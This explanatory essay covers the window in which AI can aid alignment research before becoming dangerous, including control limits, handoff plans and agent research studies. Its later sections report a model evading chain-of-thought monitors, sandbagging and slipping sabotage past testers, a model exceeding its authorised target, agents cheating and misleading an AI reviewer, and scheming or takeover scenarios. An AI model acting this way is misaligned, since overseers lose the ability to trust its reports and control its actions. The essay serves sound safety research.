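# The window when AI can help with alignment research but is not yet catastrophically dangerous

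## Why AI help with alignment depends on timing

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Many plans for making very capable AI safe rely on AI systems to do much of this research. They assume a period when AI is good enough at research to help but still too weak, or too well contained, to cause a catastrophe. Nobody has shown that such a period exists, and if it does, it could last weeks or years.

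### What alignment research is, and why people may not be able to do enough of it

Much of the work looks like ordinary experimental science. Suppose a language model tends to deceive its users. A researcher thinks of a training method or a set of examples that might make it more honest, trains the model with it, and scores the result on a public test of deception. The researcher then checks whether the model is also more honest in situations unlike those in the test, and whether the training has made it worse at other tasks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, describe this loop as slow and say that a shortage of human researchers' time still limits progress. The same loop applies to models that flatter people or give harmful instructions in response to cleverly worded requests.

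Other projects prepare for models that do not exist yet. Anthropic's post *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) mentions an experiment in which the company's model Claude looked for effective ways to use weak AI models as "teachers" that supervise the training of a stronger "student". The weak teachers stand in for people, who will have to supervise work they cannot fully judge if AI systems become much more intelligent than they are. It would help to know beforehand how well such supervision can work.

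Alignment research is somewhat loosely defined. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith includes work on AI systems' motives and on overseeing and monitoring them, but excludes efforts to make the wider world more resilient, such as better cybersecurity or faster vaccines. In a companion essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he separates empirical work, like the two examples above, from conceptual work, where no experiment or proof can settle a question and people have to judge the arguments by thinking about them. He expects conceptual work to be harder to automate because it is harder to tell whether an AI has done it well.

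Nobody knows how much alignment research remains to be done, but there are reasons to expect a lot. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) points out that current alignment methods depend on people supervising AI, and that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. On that view, these methods stop working at about the point where failure would do the most harm, and somebody has to invent new ones.

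The work may also have to happen quickly. AI increasingly does the research that makes AI more capable. Carlsmith argues that if this research uses huge amounts of fast AI labour while alignment research still depends on a small number of people, those people will probably run out of time, unless the alignment problem turns out to need little work or developers hold back. Hobbhahn (2025), in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, adds that safety is already neglected compared with capabilities. *Sequent*, the June 2026 announcement of a new non-profit research organisation, says it is unclear whether alignment will be ready by the time superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives, which its founders think could be within a few years. They are investing heavily in automation for that reason.

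The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing alignment non-profit, have the same worries but draw the opposite conclusion. As Carlsmith understands their view, AI labour will not be both safe and useful until people have made radical progress on alignment, which will take enhanced human minds and probably a long global pause.

### Two levels of ability and the gap between them

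As AI becomes more capable, it reaches a level at which it starts to speed up alignment research substantially (the lower edge) and a level at which it could cause a catastrophe despite all the safeguards people have put in place (the upper edge). The window is the range of ability between these edges, and the time that AI development spends in that range.

Developers can use AI for alignment research at tolerable risk if it becomes able to help significantly before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. The size of this window depends on how far apart those two points are. If AI becomes dangerous first, there is no window, because people would have to trust any AI able to help significantly before the research had given them grounds to do so.

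The upper edge of the window depends on both the AI and the countermeasures in place. Countermeasures are everything that limits the harm a model of given ability can do, such as security, limits on access, monitoring and society's defences. Carlsmith defines a "sweet spot" as the window in which AI can radically improve safety work but has no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. Better countermeasures extend the window, and AI can help build them.

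Knowing the width of the gap is still not enough to tell how much alignment research gets done. Suppose, for illustration, that human researchers would take two years to cross the gap without AI help. If AI makes capabilities research ten times faster, the crossing takes about ten weeks. If AI also makes alignment research ten times faster, those ten weeks yield two years' worth of alignment progress. The two speed-ups cancel, because researchers without AI help would also have made two years' worth of alignment progress during their two-year crossing.

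If the gap would take *w* years at the human pace, and AI multiplies the speed of capabilities research by *c* and that of alignment research by *a*, the window lasts *w*/*c* years and yields *w* × *a*/*c* years' worth of alignment progress. The two-year gap yields ten years' worth if *a* is ten and *c* is two, but under five months' worth if the figures are swapped. The formula is only a guide, because real speed-ups would change as AI improved, but it shows that a large research speed-up helps alignment little if capabilities research speeds up by the same factor.

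In March 2022, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, warned that a system good enough to do alignment research may be close to one that speeds up AI progress more than alignment progress, because researchers in the two fields spend most of their time on similar tasks (quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*). Carlsmith sees two ways for developers to handle this, which they can combine. They can make alignment and the other parts of safety advance fast enough to keep up with capabilities, or use AI to get better at judging risk and holding development back.

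### What a single scale of ability leaves out

The discussion so far has treated ability as a single number. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay called that an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one in a toy model, and Carlsmith replied that he had chosen his own balance between simplicity and subtlety. Real models are strong at some kinds of task and weak at others. Hobbhahn thinks people can hand much of the technical work on testing and monitoring models to AI before AI can meaningfully help with threat modelling, which means working out how an AI might do harm. If so, the window's lower edge differs between parts of alignment research. Dangerous skills may also arrive at different times, so a model might be very good at breaking into computers but very bad at designing a pathogen.

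A widely used measure of AI capability is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so a model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take that person four hours. Hobbhahn uses similar task lengths to sketch how research might be automated. He expects an AI that can do well-defined projects of 30 minutes to have mostly useless ideas, and one that can do four-hour projects to have ideas that are hit and miss. Once an AI can do projects lasting months, even loosely defined ones, he expects its ideas to be as good as a top researcher's. He did not measure this progression, but if he is right, a model could save researchers a great deal of labour long before it could direct the research.

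A model might also have the skill to do alignment research but not use it as intended. Scheming is when an AI hides its aims and behaves well to gain power or avoid correction later. Carlsmith worries that a scheming model asked to do alignment research would sabotage it or hold back its best work, because good research would threaten its plans. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that even AIs with no hidden aims could produce convincing safety assessments that are catastrophically wrong, because much of the work is hard to check.

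How much AI can help with alignment depends on time as well as ability. Takeoff speed is how fast AI moves from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In a June 2026 preprint, Lermen traces the idea that AI might drive its own improvement to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. A fast takeoff shortens the window, which affects some preparations more than others because some hardly speed up at all. Hobbhahn mentions physical security, which can take months or years to improve, and the habits of organisations, which are about as slow to change.

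A developer that wants to stay in the window longer has to consider its lead time, which is how long it could stop advancing before a competitor caught up. A company six months ahead could spend up to six months on alignment and still be level with its nearest rival, but one two weeks ahead would have two weeks unless its rivals stopped too.

At some point, called the handoff, people may let AI systems take over managing further AI development and its safety. The summary that accompanies *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a plan that ends with something close to this, in which people give AI primary responsibility for research once it outperforms them at every relevant alignment task. People can use the window without going that far. As Carlsmith notes, AI could work at the level of the best human experts while people still checked the results and stepped in when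 they found a problem.

"Catastrophe" can also mean three different things. Misuse is harm by people using AI, for example to make a biological weapon. Misalignment is harm by an AI acting against its overseers' intent. Structural disruption is harm from the way AI changes economies, politics and the rivalry between states, and it can happen without either of the others. Carlsmith's definition of the sweet spot concerns misalignment, where AI itself could disempower humanity. A model well short of that level might still be dangerous if a terrorist used it, so the window could close earlier than his definition implies.

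### Where the plan comes from and why it is urgent

The best-known early version of the plan is OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). Leike and his co-authors hoped AI could take over almost all the intellectual labour of alignment research while people moved to reviewing it. They thought this feasible because reviewing research is easier than producing it, and because an AI would need human-level skill only in the relevant fields, which should make it easier to align than a general-purpose system. They also acknowledged the most serious objection to the plan, that the least capable models that could help might already be too dangerous. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it at vast scale, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's name is no longer in use,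 but Bowkis and colleagues still describe automated alignment research as a leading proposal in 2026.

In 2022 OpenAI wrote that its models were not yet capable enough to serve as research assistants. By late 2026 AI is doing a growing share of the work inside the laboratories. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic doubled in a year, largely because AI speeds up the company's own development. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic now warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, according to *AI #193*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter. Both reports concern AI progress in general, so they are evidence that *c* in the formula above is rising but don't show how fast *a*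 is rising with it. Over the same year, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the real systems of outside organisations during security tests.

Nobody knows how much time is left. In *AI #195*, from November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, but added that they might not. Hobbhahn thinks it plausible that a period of three months to three years will largely decide whether AI becomes the best or the worst technology humanity has built.

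Carlsmith thinks the window may not exist, or may be so narrow that development passes through it before anyone can use it. So it matters how long the window lasts and what would end it, whether that is an AI that people can no longer contain or an earlier harm from misuse or political upheaval. People might be able to widen the window with better countermeasures or models that are good at research and bad at dangerous things, or prolong it by slowing down. The most ambitious proposal for slowing down is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his team. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the scenario, in which the United States and China strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040 and leaves a cautious decade for solving alignment.

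Even a long window would help little if developers used it for something else. One of Carlsmith's biggest practical worries is that companies may give too little of their AI, computing power and staff to safety when other projects compete for them.

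## How the start and end of the window are defined

The lower edge of the window depends on which task AI is meant to speed up and by how much. Let *a*(*x*) be the speed-up that AI of ability *x* gives on one task within alignment research, and let *k* be the smallest speed-up that counts as substantial, perhaps two or three. The lower edge for that task is the lowest *x* at which *a*(*x*) reaches *k*. Harder tasks have higher lower edges. Carlsmith applies the same idea to safety work in general, and suggests that AI might be able to help rival developers coordinate before it can help with alignment research.

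Setting the upper edge requires deciding how much risk to accept. Let *r* be the highest probability of catastrophe that people will accept over some period, and *R*(*x*, *m*) the probability of catastrophe in that period from AI of ability *x* with countermeasures *m*. If *R* rises with *x*, the upper edge is the highest *x* at which *R*(*x*, *m*) is no greater than *r*. Better countermeasures lower *R*, which moves the edge up even if the model doesn't change, and the edge moves back down if they lapse.

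Each kind of catastrophe has its own *R*, and so its own upper edge. *Risk Areas*, a summary of a report on AI safety and security, groups harms that similar measures can reduce into misuse, misalignment, mistakes (where an AI causes harm without knowing it) and structural risks. A measure that works against one group may do little against another. For example, faster vaccines help against an engineered disease, but they don't stop an AI from sabotaging its successor's training. The window closes at the lowest of the upper edges, or a little below it, because several risks that are each just tolerable may be intolerable together.

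An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose AI ability is scored from 0 to 100, and AI substantially speeds up running experiments at 40 and conceptual alignment work at 70. The window's upper edge is 60 for misuse, 75 for structural disruption and 80 for misalignment. Better defences then raise the edge for misuse to 78.

| Alignment task | Lower edge | Window before the better defences | Window after them |
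|---|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | 40 | 40 to 60 | 40 to 75 |
| Conceptual work | 70 | None | 70 to 75 |

There was no window for conceptual work before, and now there is a narrow one. The window for experiments was already fairly wide. Raising the misuse threshold further would not extend the window, because structural disruption now closes it at 75.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, disputes that there will be a clear gap in time between AI that can do expert-level AI research on its own and powerful AI agents deployed at scale. It argues that general AI won't arrive at a single moment, because models' abilities are uneven and the economy will adopt them unevenly. This is a good objection to the idea that the window opens on a particular date. It is a weaker objection to the definitions above, which let each task have its own lower edge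 and don't treat wide deployment as the end of the window. But wide deployment would probably bring structural disruption closer, so if the essay is right, the window for the most demanding research could be short.

### The thresholds in the AI 2040 roadmap

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, has a supplement on alignment that defines thresholds much like the start and end of this window. The supplement is a roadmap that sets out the thinking of Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, two of the scenario's six named authors, who call it a very rough draft. It mainly covers a world with no international deal, where a responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months and is willing to slow down for several months to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Greenblatt and Larsen don't claim that their plan would make this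 world safe, and they say that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome.

Greenblatt and Larsen call the earliest threshold initial transformative AI. A model reaches it by speeding up the labour in AI research more than threefold, or by being able to do virtually all of a fairly senior research engineer's job as it was in early 2025. The period before this is preparation, when AI is too weak to be a major threat to humanity's existence or to transform safety research. *The Checklist*, an earlier plan, also starts with a preparation chapter. Around the threshold, they expect that AI will become very useful for safety work and that a scheming model could cause serious problems if nobody took precautions. So on their account, the window opens at about the time when countermeasures against scheming become necessary.

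Initial transformative AI is only a rough marker of the start of the window, because it is defined by the speed-up of AI research in general. Greenblatt and Larsen expect safety research to speed up less, since more of it is confused and hard to check. One estimate in the roadmap sets the safety speed-up at the general speed-up raised to the power of 0.6. A threefold general speed-up then gives a safety speed-up of about 1.9, and a fifteenfold one, which the roadmap associates with AI that outperforms people at coding, gives about 5. With these figures, the formula *w* × *a*/*c* gives 0.64 years' worth of safety research during progress that would take people a year at the threefold level, and 0.34 at the fifteenfold level. On this estimate, safety research falls further behind as AI improves unless somebody slows capabilities down.

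The next threshold in the roadmap is the minimum handoff level (Min-H). AI at this level has enough general ability for a handoff if it is also aligned and has had any narrow extra training it needs. It can at least automate AI research and the continuing technical work on safety. The threshold concerns ability alone, so a model can reach it and still be unfit for a handoff. Larsen's 80% interval for how much such AI would speed up AI research is 5 to 100 times, and he says he is pretty uncertain even about that range. The speedup depends heavily on the AI's capability profile. If handoff requires conceptual research and AI stays relatively bad at it, AI will be extraordinarily good at the rest of AI research by the time it reaches Min-H.

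The containment limit, or Max-C, is the highest level of ability at which people can still control AI without trusting it. Above this limit, either the AI can defeat the controls or the controls are too burdensome for the useful work people get from it. The limit is close to the upper edge for misalignment, except that the window can also close because containment has become too burdensome. Greenblatt and Larsen expect the containment limit to be above the minimum handoff level, but they say this is uncertain.

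### When to stop

Their default is to keep raising AI's general ability until it reaches the minimum handoff level, stop there, and spend most of the company's lead time making the AI fit for a handoff. They explain this only loosely, but the reasoning seems to be that a pause achieves more when AI is more useful. Once capabilities research stops, *c* no longer matters, and a six-month pause yields six months' worth of safety research multiplied by *a*. By the estimate above, that is about one year's worth at initial transformative AI and two and a half years' worth at the fifteenfold level. Researchers who pause later can also study more powerful systems. The argument assumes that the risk of disaster on the way to the minimum handoff level is fairly low compared with the risk beyond it.

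Carlsmith makes the same case for pausing inside the window instead of before it, but he also gives reasons to doubt it. The total amount of slowing down that developers will accept may not be fixed. An early slowdown could make later ones easier by giving people practice at coordinating and by building the infrastructure for it. A plan to race ahead and stop just before AI becomes too dangerous also invites the suspicion that nobody will stop. Greenblatt and Larsen have a similar worry. They guess that companies will raise capabilities past both the minimum handoff level and the containment limit, and that AI will end up in charge by default as people become too slow to follow what is going on.

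*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Greenblatt works, argues for going no further than the minimum handoff level. Smarter AI is more likely to scheme, is harder to oversee, and does more damage if somebody steals it or uses it to seize power. Its extra speed also wouldn't help much. AI at about the level of top human experts might already run more than 30 times faster than people. People would still need at least a few months to work out how to hand over safely, and replacing AI that works 20 times faster than people with AI that works 500 times faster would not shorten that time.

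The roadmap describes circumstances in which a company should slow down sooner. The company might have a large enough lead to pause early and still have time left at the minimum handoff level. Its security might be so poor that its foreign rivals advance mainly by stealing its models and methods, in which case slowing down would barely reduce its lead, because they would slow down too. Or its controls might stop working before the minimum handoff level. Even then, Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some risk of losing control along the way to save time for the later work.

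A company might also have reason to continue past the minimum handoff level without handing over. Its controls might work on smarter AI, letting the company get more research done, though Greenblatt and Larsen doubt this would help, because people would still have to understand the results. It might have strong evidence that more capable models would not scheme, but still have work to do before a handoff. It might have a goal other than a handoff, such as using AI to enhance human minds. Or its safety team might be unable to stop the company and have to wait for more capable AI to get the basic work done.

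Greenblatt and Larsen would save part of the lead time for after the handoff, because the AI in charge must align its successors while staying ahead of rivals. Redwood Research tentatively estimates a greater than 90% chance that a well-prepared AI could do this with about a month of lead. A commenter on *The Checklist* wanted over three years between AI that people can safely defer to and the point when competition forces them to build substantially superhuman AI, though neither figure is based on measurement.

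*Diagram early handoff improve conceptual reasoning*, a LessWrong post, considers a case where a rival is three months behind and safe superintelligence needs 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress, so the work would take 100 to 500 times as long as the time available. The post argues that this is a reason to hand over to AI early, since AI gets less done when it has to keep waiting for people to catch up. The estimate also casts doubt on the claim that AI working 20 times faster would be fast enough. Redwood Research would reply that the AI can gain more time, for example through deals with rivals, and can decide for itself whether to build a faster successor.

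### If containment fails before handoff is possible

The plan may fail if the containment limit is below the minimum handoff level. Redwood Research describes one way this could happen. Handoff involves subjects where data is scarce, so it may require AI that learns from a few examples as well as the best human experts do. Because AI can train on far more data than any person sees in a lifetime, an AI that learned this efficiently might soon far exceed human ability in most fields. People might then be unable to contain it by the time it was ready to take over their work.

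In this case, there would still be a window from initial transformative AI to the containment limit. People could do a good deal of alignment research in it, but they could not reach the minimum handoff level without passing through a range where they had to trust AI that was not yet good enough to take charge. They could stop at the containment limit and do the hardest work themselves with help from weaker AI, for as long as their lead lasted. They could train AI narrowly in the skills that handoff requires, so that it needed less general ability. Or they could go past the limit and gamble that the AI was not scheming.

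The roadmap also considers exits that don't involve a handoff. One is whole brain emulation, which would run human minds on computers at AI speed. The roadmap's very low-confidence guess is that this would take three to five years of enormous effort with powerful AI, so it is almost hopeless for a company with a lead of a year or less. Another is for the company to stop, let a competitor overtake it, and give that competitor its safety research. Greenblatt and Larsen think this might look obviously right in hindsight, but they doubt that a chief executive would ever choose it.

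In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust. In principle, AI could make all the important decisions while being controlled too tightly to seize power, though Kokotajlo finds this hard to imagine. Handing over trust without handing over decisions is easier to imagine and more worrying. Above the containment limit, people are trusting the AI even if they still make every decision, because nothing would stop it if it turned against them.

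### Cases that test the definitions

Suppose a model would be dangerous in anyone's hands, but the developer keeps it on the company's own computers. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, suggests what such a model might do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a test on 20 recently disclosed security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability, and describes how OpenAI secured the model internally, including through stricter isolation, encrypted copies and monitoring of everything the model does.

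By the definition above, a model like this can be below the upper edge for misuse as long as such measures hold. A single theft could immediately put it above the edge. Keeping a model in-house helps much less against misalignment. Greenblatt and Larsen worry most that AI will plant hidden flaws in its successors, which it would do while working inside the company. They worry less about escape, because most of the leading developer's computing power is inside the company too. Insiders could also use the model to seize power.

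A million copies of a model that is harmless on its own might together disrupt an economy or overwhelm the people who are supposed to check their work, even though each copy is no more capable than the original. The copies would also share the same faults, so many of them might make the same misjudgment at the same time. For the definitions to work, *x* has to describe the whole deployment, including how many copies run, how fast, and what they have access to. A developer could then cross the upper edge by buying more chips to run the same model.

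Running many copies of an AI also lowers the capability level at which the window starts, because a million mediocre assistants can run more experiments than one. Redwood Research would prefer more and faster copies to smarter ones, provided that each is capable enough, because it thinks less capable AI is less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. Extra copies probably widen the window more for experiments, which people can divide up and check, than for conceptual work, where good judgement is scarce.

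The hardest case is a very capable model that has no wish to do harm. If it really is harmless, the probability of a takeover is low, and the model seems to be inside the window however capable it is. But Carlsmith's definition ends the window when AI has the option of disempowering humanity, whether or not it would want to.

Carlsmith's version is more useful here because the window is meant to let people get help from AI before they know whether they can trust it. If the upper edge depended on the AI's motives, they would have to work out its motives first, which is a large part of what they want the AI's help with. So good motives should not count as a countermeasure, though they matter for deciding whether to hand over to AI or go beyond the window. Good motives also don't rule out every harm, since a well-meaning model can still make mistakes or help a user who hides what the help is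 for.

It is hard to establish from a model's behaviour that its motives are good, and Astra is an example. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the company's most aligned. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases when run without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra did so in none. But this test covers one kind of misbehaviour, and six days after the release OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

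### Whether anyone could tell that an edge had been crossed

Developers have to infer the upper edge of the window from tests, because crossing it to find out would be too dangerous. Tests provide stronger evidence that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a well-defended computer has the skill to do so, but one that fails may either lack the skill or be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. Sandbagging could also hide the lower edge by making a model look less useful for research than it is.

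A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found signs of this recognition in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI also looks for metagaming, its term for a model reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. Signs of either do not prove that Astra behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it, but they make good test results weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use.

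One partial remedy is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. A model that plans to fail a test may say so there. Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called this method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. About a year later, Astra's system card reported a "substantial decrease" in how well the method works, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade their monitors, it could sandbag undetected and sometimes get sabotage past them.

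However, Astra was mostly following instructions when it evaded the monitors, and OpenAI has seen no evidence that it hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI therefore thinks the problem may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Forkast also reports that monitors which look only at a model's actions work better on Astra than on Sol. That helps with catching sabotage, but less with finding the upper edge of the window, because a model can take exactly the same actions whether it fails deliberately or honestly.

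OpenAI attributes little or none of the decline to recurrent depth, a new technique that lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on LessWrong, expresses doubt about OpenAI's account. Forkast reports that Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, has warned that scaling up this kind of hidden computation could make reading the chain of thought useless. If he is right, the chain of thought will become least useful just as models approach the upper edge of the window.

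The decline also makes it harder to compare one model with the next. In a simulation on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better alignment, and it may well be, but a model that had only become better at hiding its misbehaviour would also receive fewer flags.

Developers therefore have to leave a margin for error. If they can measure a model's ability only to within *e* points, they must stop *e* points short of the upper edge to be sure of staying below it. This shrinks the usable window by *e* points, and if *e* is as large as the gap between the edges, the window exists but nobody can safely use it. In the invented example, an error of five points would remove the whole usable window for conceptual work, even after the better defences.

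## How much alignment research current AI can do

AI is probably just capable enough to help with some kinds of alignment research, but not others. In one 2026 study, agents found better ways to fix misbehaving models than experienced researchers did. In another study, published within weeks of the first, agents wrote two research papers that expert reviewers rejected outright. The main experiments in both studies used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks.

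### Three types of alignment work

*Three types of automated alignment work*, an essay by Cotton-Barratt (2026) for the research organisation Forethought, divides the field into empirical research, conceptual research and direct work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments, given some idea of what alignment is. Conceptual research works out what people should aim for and how to measure it. Direct work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by checking its training data for examples that would teach it bad habits. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

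He counts designing benchmarks (standard tests that produce a score) as conceptual research, even though the people who run experiments usually design them too. Designing them is often the hardest part of their job. An agent could run thousands of experiments against a benchmark without being able to tell whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

Cotton-Barratt sees little need to speed up the automation of empirical alignment research, because such research takes almost the same skills as AI capabilities research, which companies are already automating. He thinks people should prepare by working out what they want the AI agents to measure.

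Conceptual research rarely gives a clear signal of progress to train an AI on. Cotton-Barratt suggests collecting good examples and building benchmarks of conceptual skill, though designing those benchmarks is itself conceptual research.

Direct work needs AI with good judgement about what a training method or a set of examples will do to a model. In the most ambitious version, an AI would take part in its own training and decide which changes would make it more aligned. That could work only if the AI already cared somewhat about being aligned and was honest with itself, and Cotton-Barratt says it would be hard to be confident of either.

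### Fixing failures that have a score

Chen and colleagues tested agents on empirical research with a clear measure of success. They assigned a team of agents to each of ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. All ten already had public benchmarks. The agents first surveyed the literature, and then five of them worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a powerful AI chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agent shared the result with the others and tried again.

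Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's performance and perfect performance, averaged over three to five benchmarks. They used a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. In the August version of the paper, the best methods closed 26% of the gap for flattery, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored).

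These gains generalised beyond the benchmarks that the agents optimised for. For all ten failures, the top method improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They nearly always reduced the failure in audits by Petri, a tool designed to provoke misbehaviour in longer conversations. The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, because agents that optimised for only one did not find a method that generalised.

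For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The participants submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the participants received $150 an hour.

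The comparison favors the agents. The researchers submitted their ideas without being able to test and revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably got lucky scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat it as a direct comparison. The experiment does show that agents can search through methods far more cheaply than people can. A researcher who tried one method every working day would need about seven months to try 150, though a good researcher might not need to try so many.

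Chen and colleagues have made their paper's claims more modest since August. They originally titled it *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the revised title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. In the revised abstract, they also write that the methods "largely" preserve the model's other abilities, and they call the human methods "one-shot". They do not claim that their results extend to research without a clear score. They haven't tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they acknowledge that their 28 researchers may not represent the best in the field.

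Chen and colleagues also found 39 cases of agents cheating in 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its method. None became a reported result. They warn that an agent more intent on getting a high score might tamper with the tests or hide its cheating better.

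### Answering an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions with no score to optimise. The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when the data given to a prediction model no longer resembles its training data. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on running its underlying model, plus computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for NeurIPS.

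The agents did the engineering without help, apart from one bug in the agent software that the team had to fix. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the team's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the two papers scored only 2/6 and 1/6.

The agents' main weakness was judgement. They began with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors' first ideas, but gave up on them after small, unconvincing experiments. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human experts later raised, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, although both finished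 with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI is about to improve itself explosively. But the researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and that agent failed in much the same way. Both companies have released stronger models since then, so the results may already understate what agents can do.

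### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, a step towards the automated AI researcher it wants by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern still needs a lot of direction. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also chose the research priorities and which results to pursue.

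A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents succeed on their own. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI cautions that changes in which tasks its staff delegate may explain some of the improvement. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Their success rate was 29% for building the environments in which developers train and test models, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Alignment research depends heavily on such environments.

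These success rates seem low compared with the engineering that Kirgis and colleagues saw. One likely reason is that their agents could set up small experiments from scratch and had days to fix their mistakes, while OpenAI's agents have to work within a large company's existing systems.

A success rate is also a poor measure of how much time people save. Suppose checking an agent's work takes a tenth as long as doing the task, and people redo every failed task themselves. A 79% success rate then makes the work 3.2 times faster, a 46% rate makes it 1.6 times faster, and a 25% rate makes it less than 1.2 times faster. People could save more time by fixing failed attempts or running several agents at once, but they would save less if the work were harder to check. On these assumptions, agents substantially speed up monitoring training runs, but not most of the other work.

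### Why judgement limits the speed-up

Even with perfect agents, the work that AI can't speed up limits how much faster a research project can go. This is Amdahl's law: if a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose a project takes nine weeks of coding and experiments and one week of deciding what to do. If AI did the coding and experiments instantly, the project would still take a week, so it would be ten times faster. If AI made them ten times faster, the project would take 1.9 weeks, so it would be about 5.3 times faster.

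OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. Computing power also limits how many experiments they can run.

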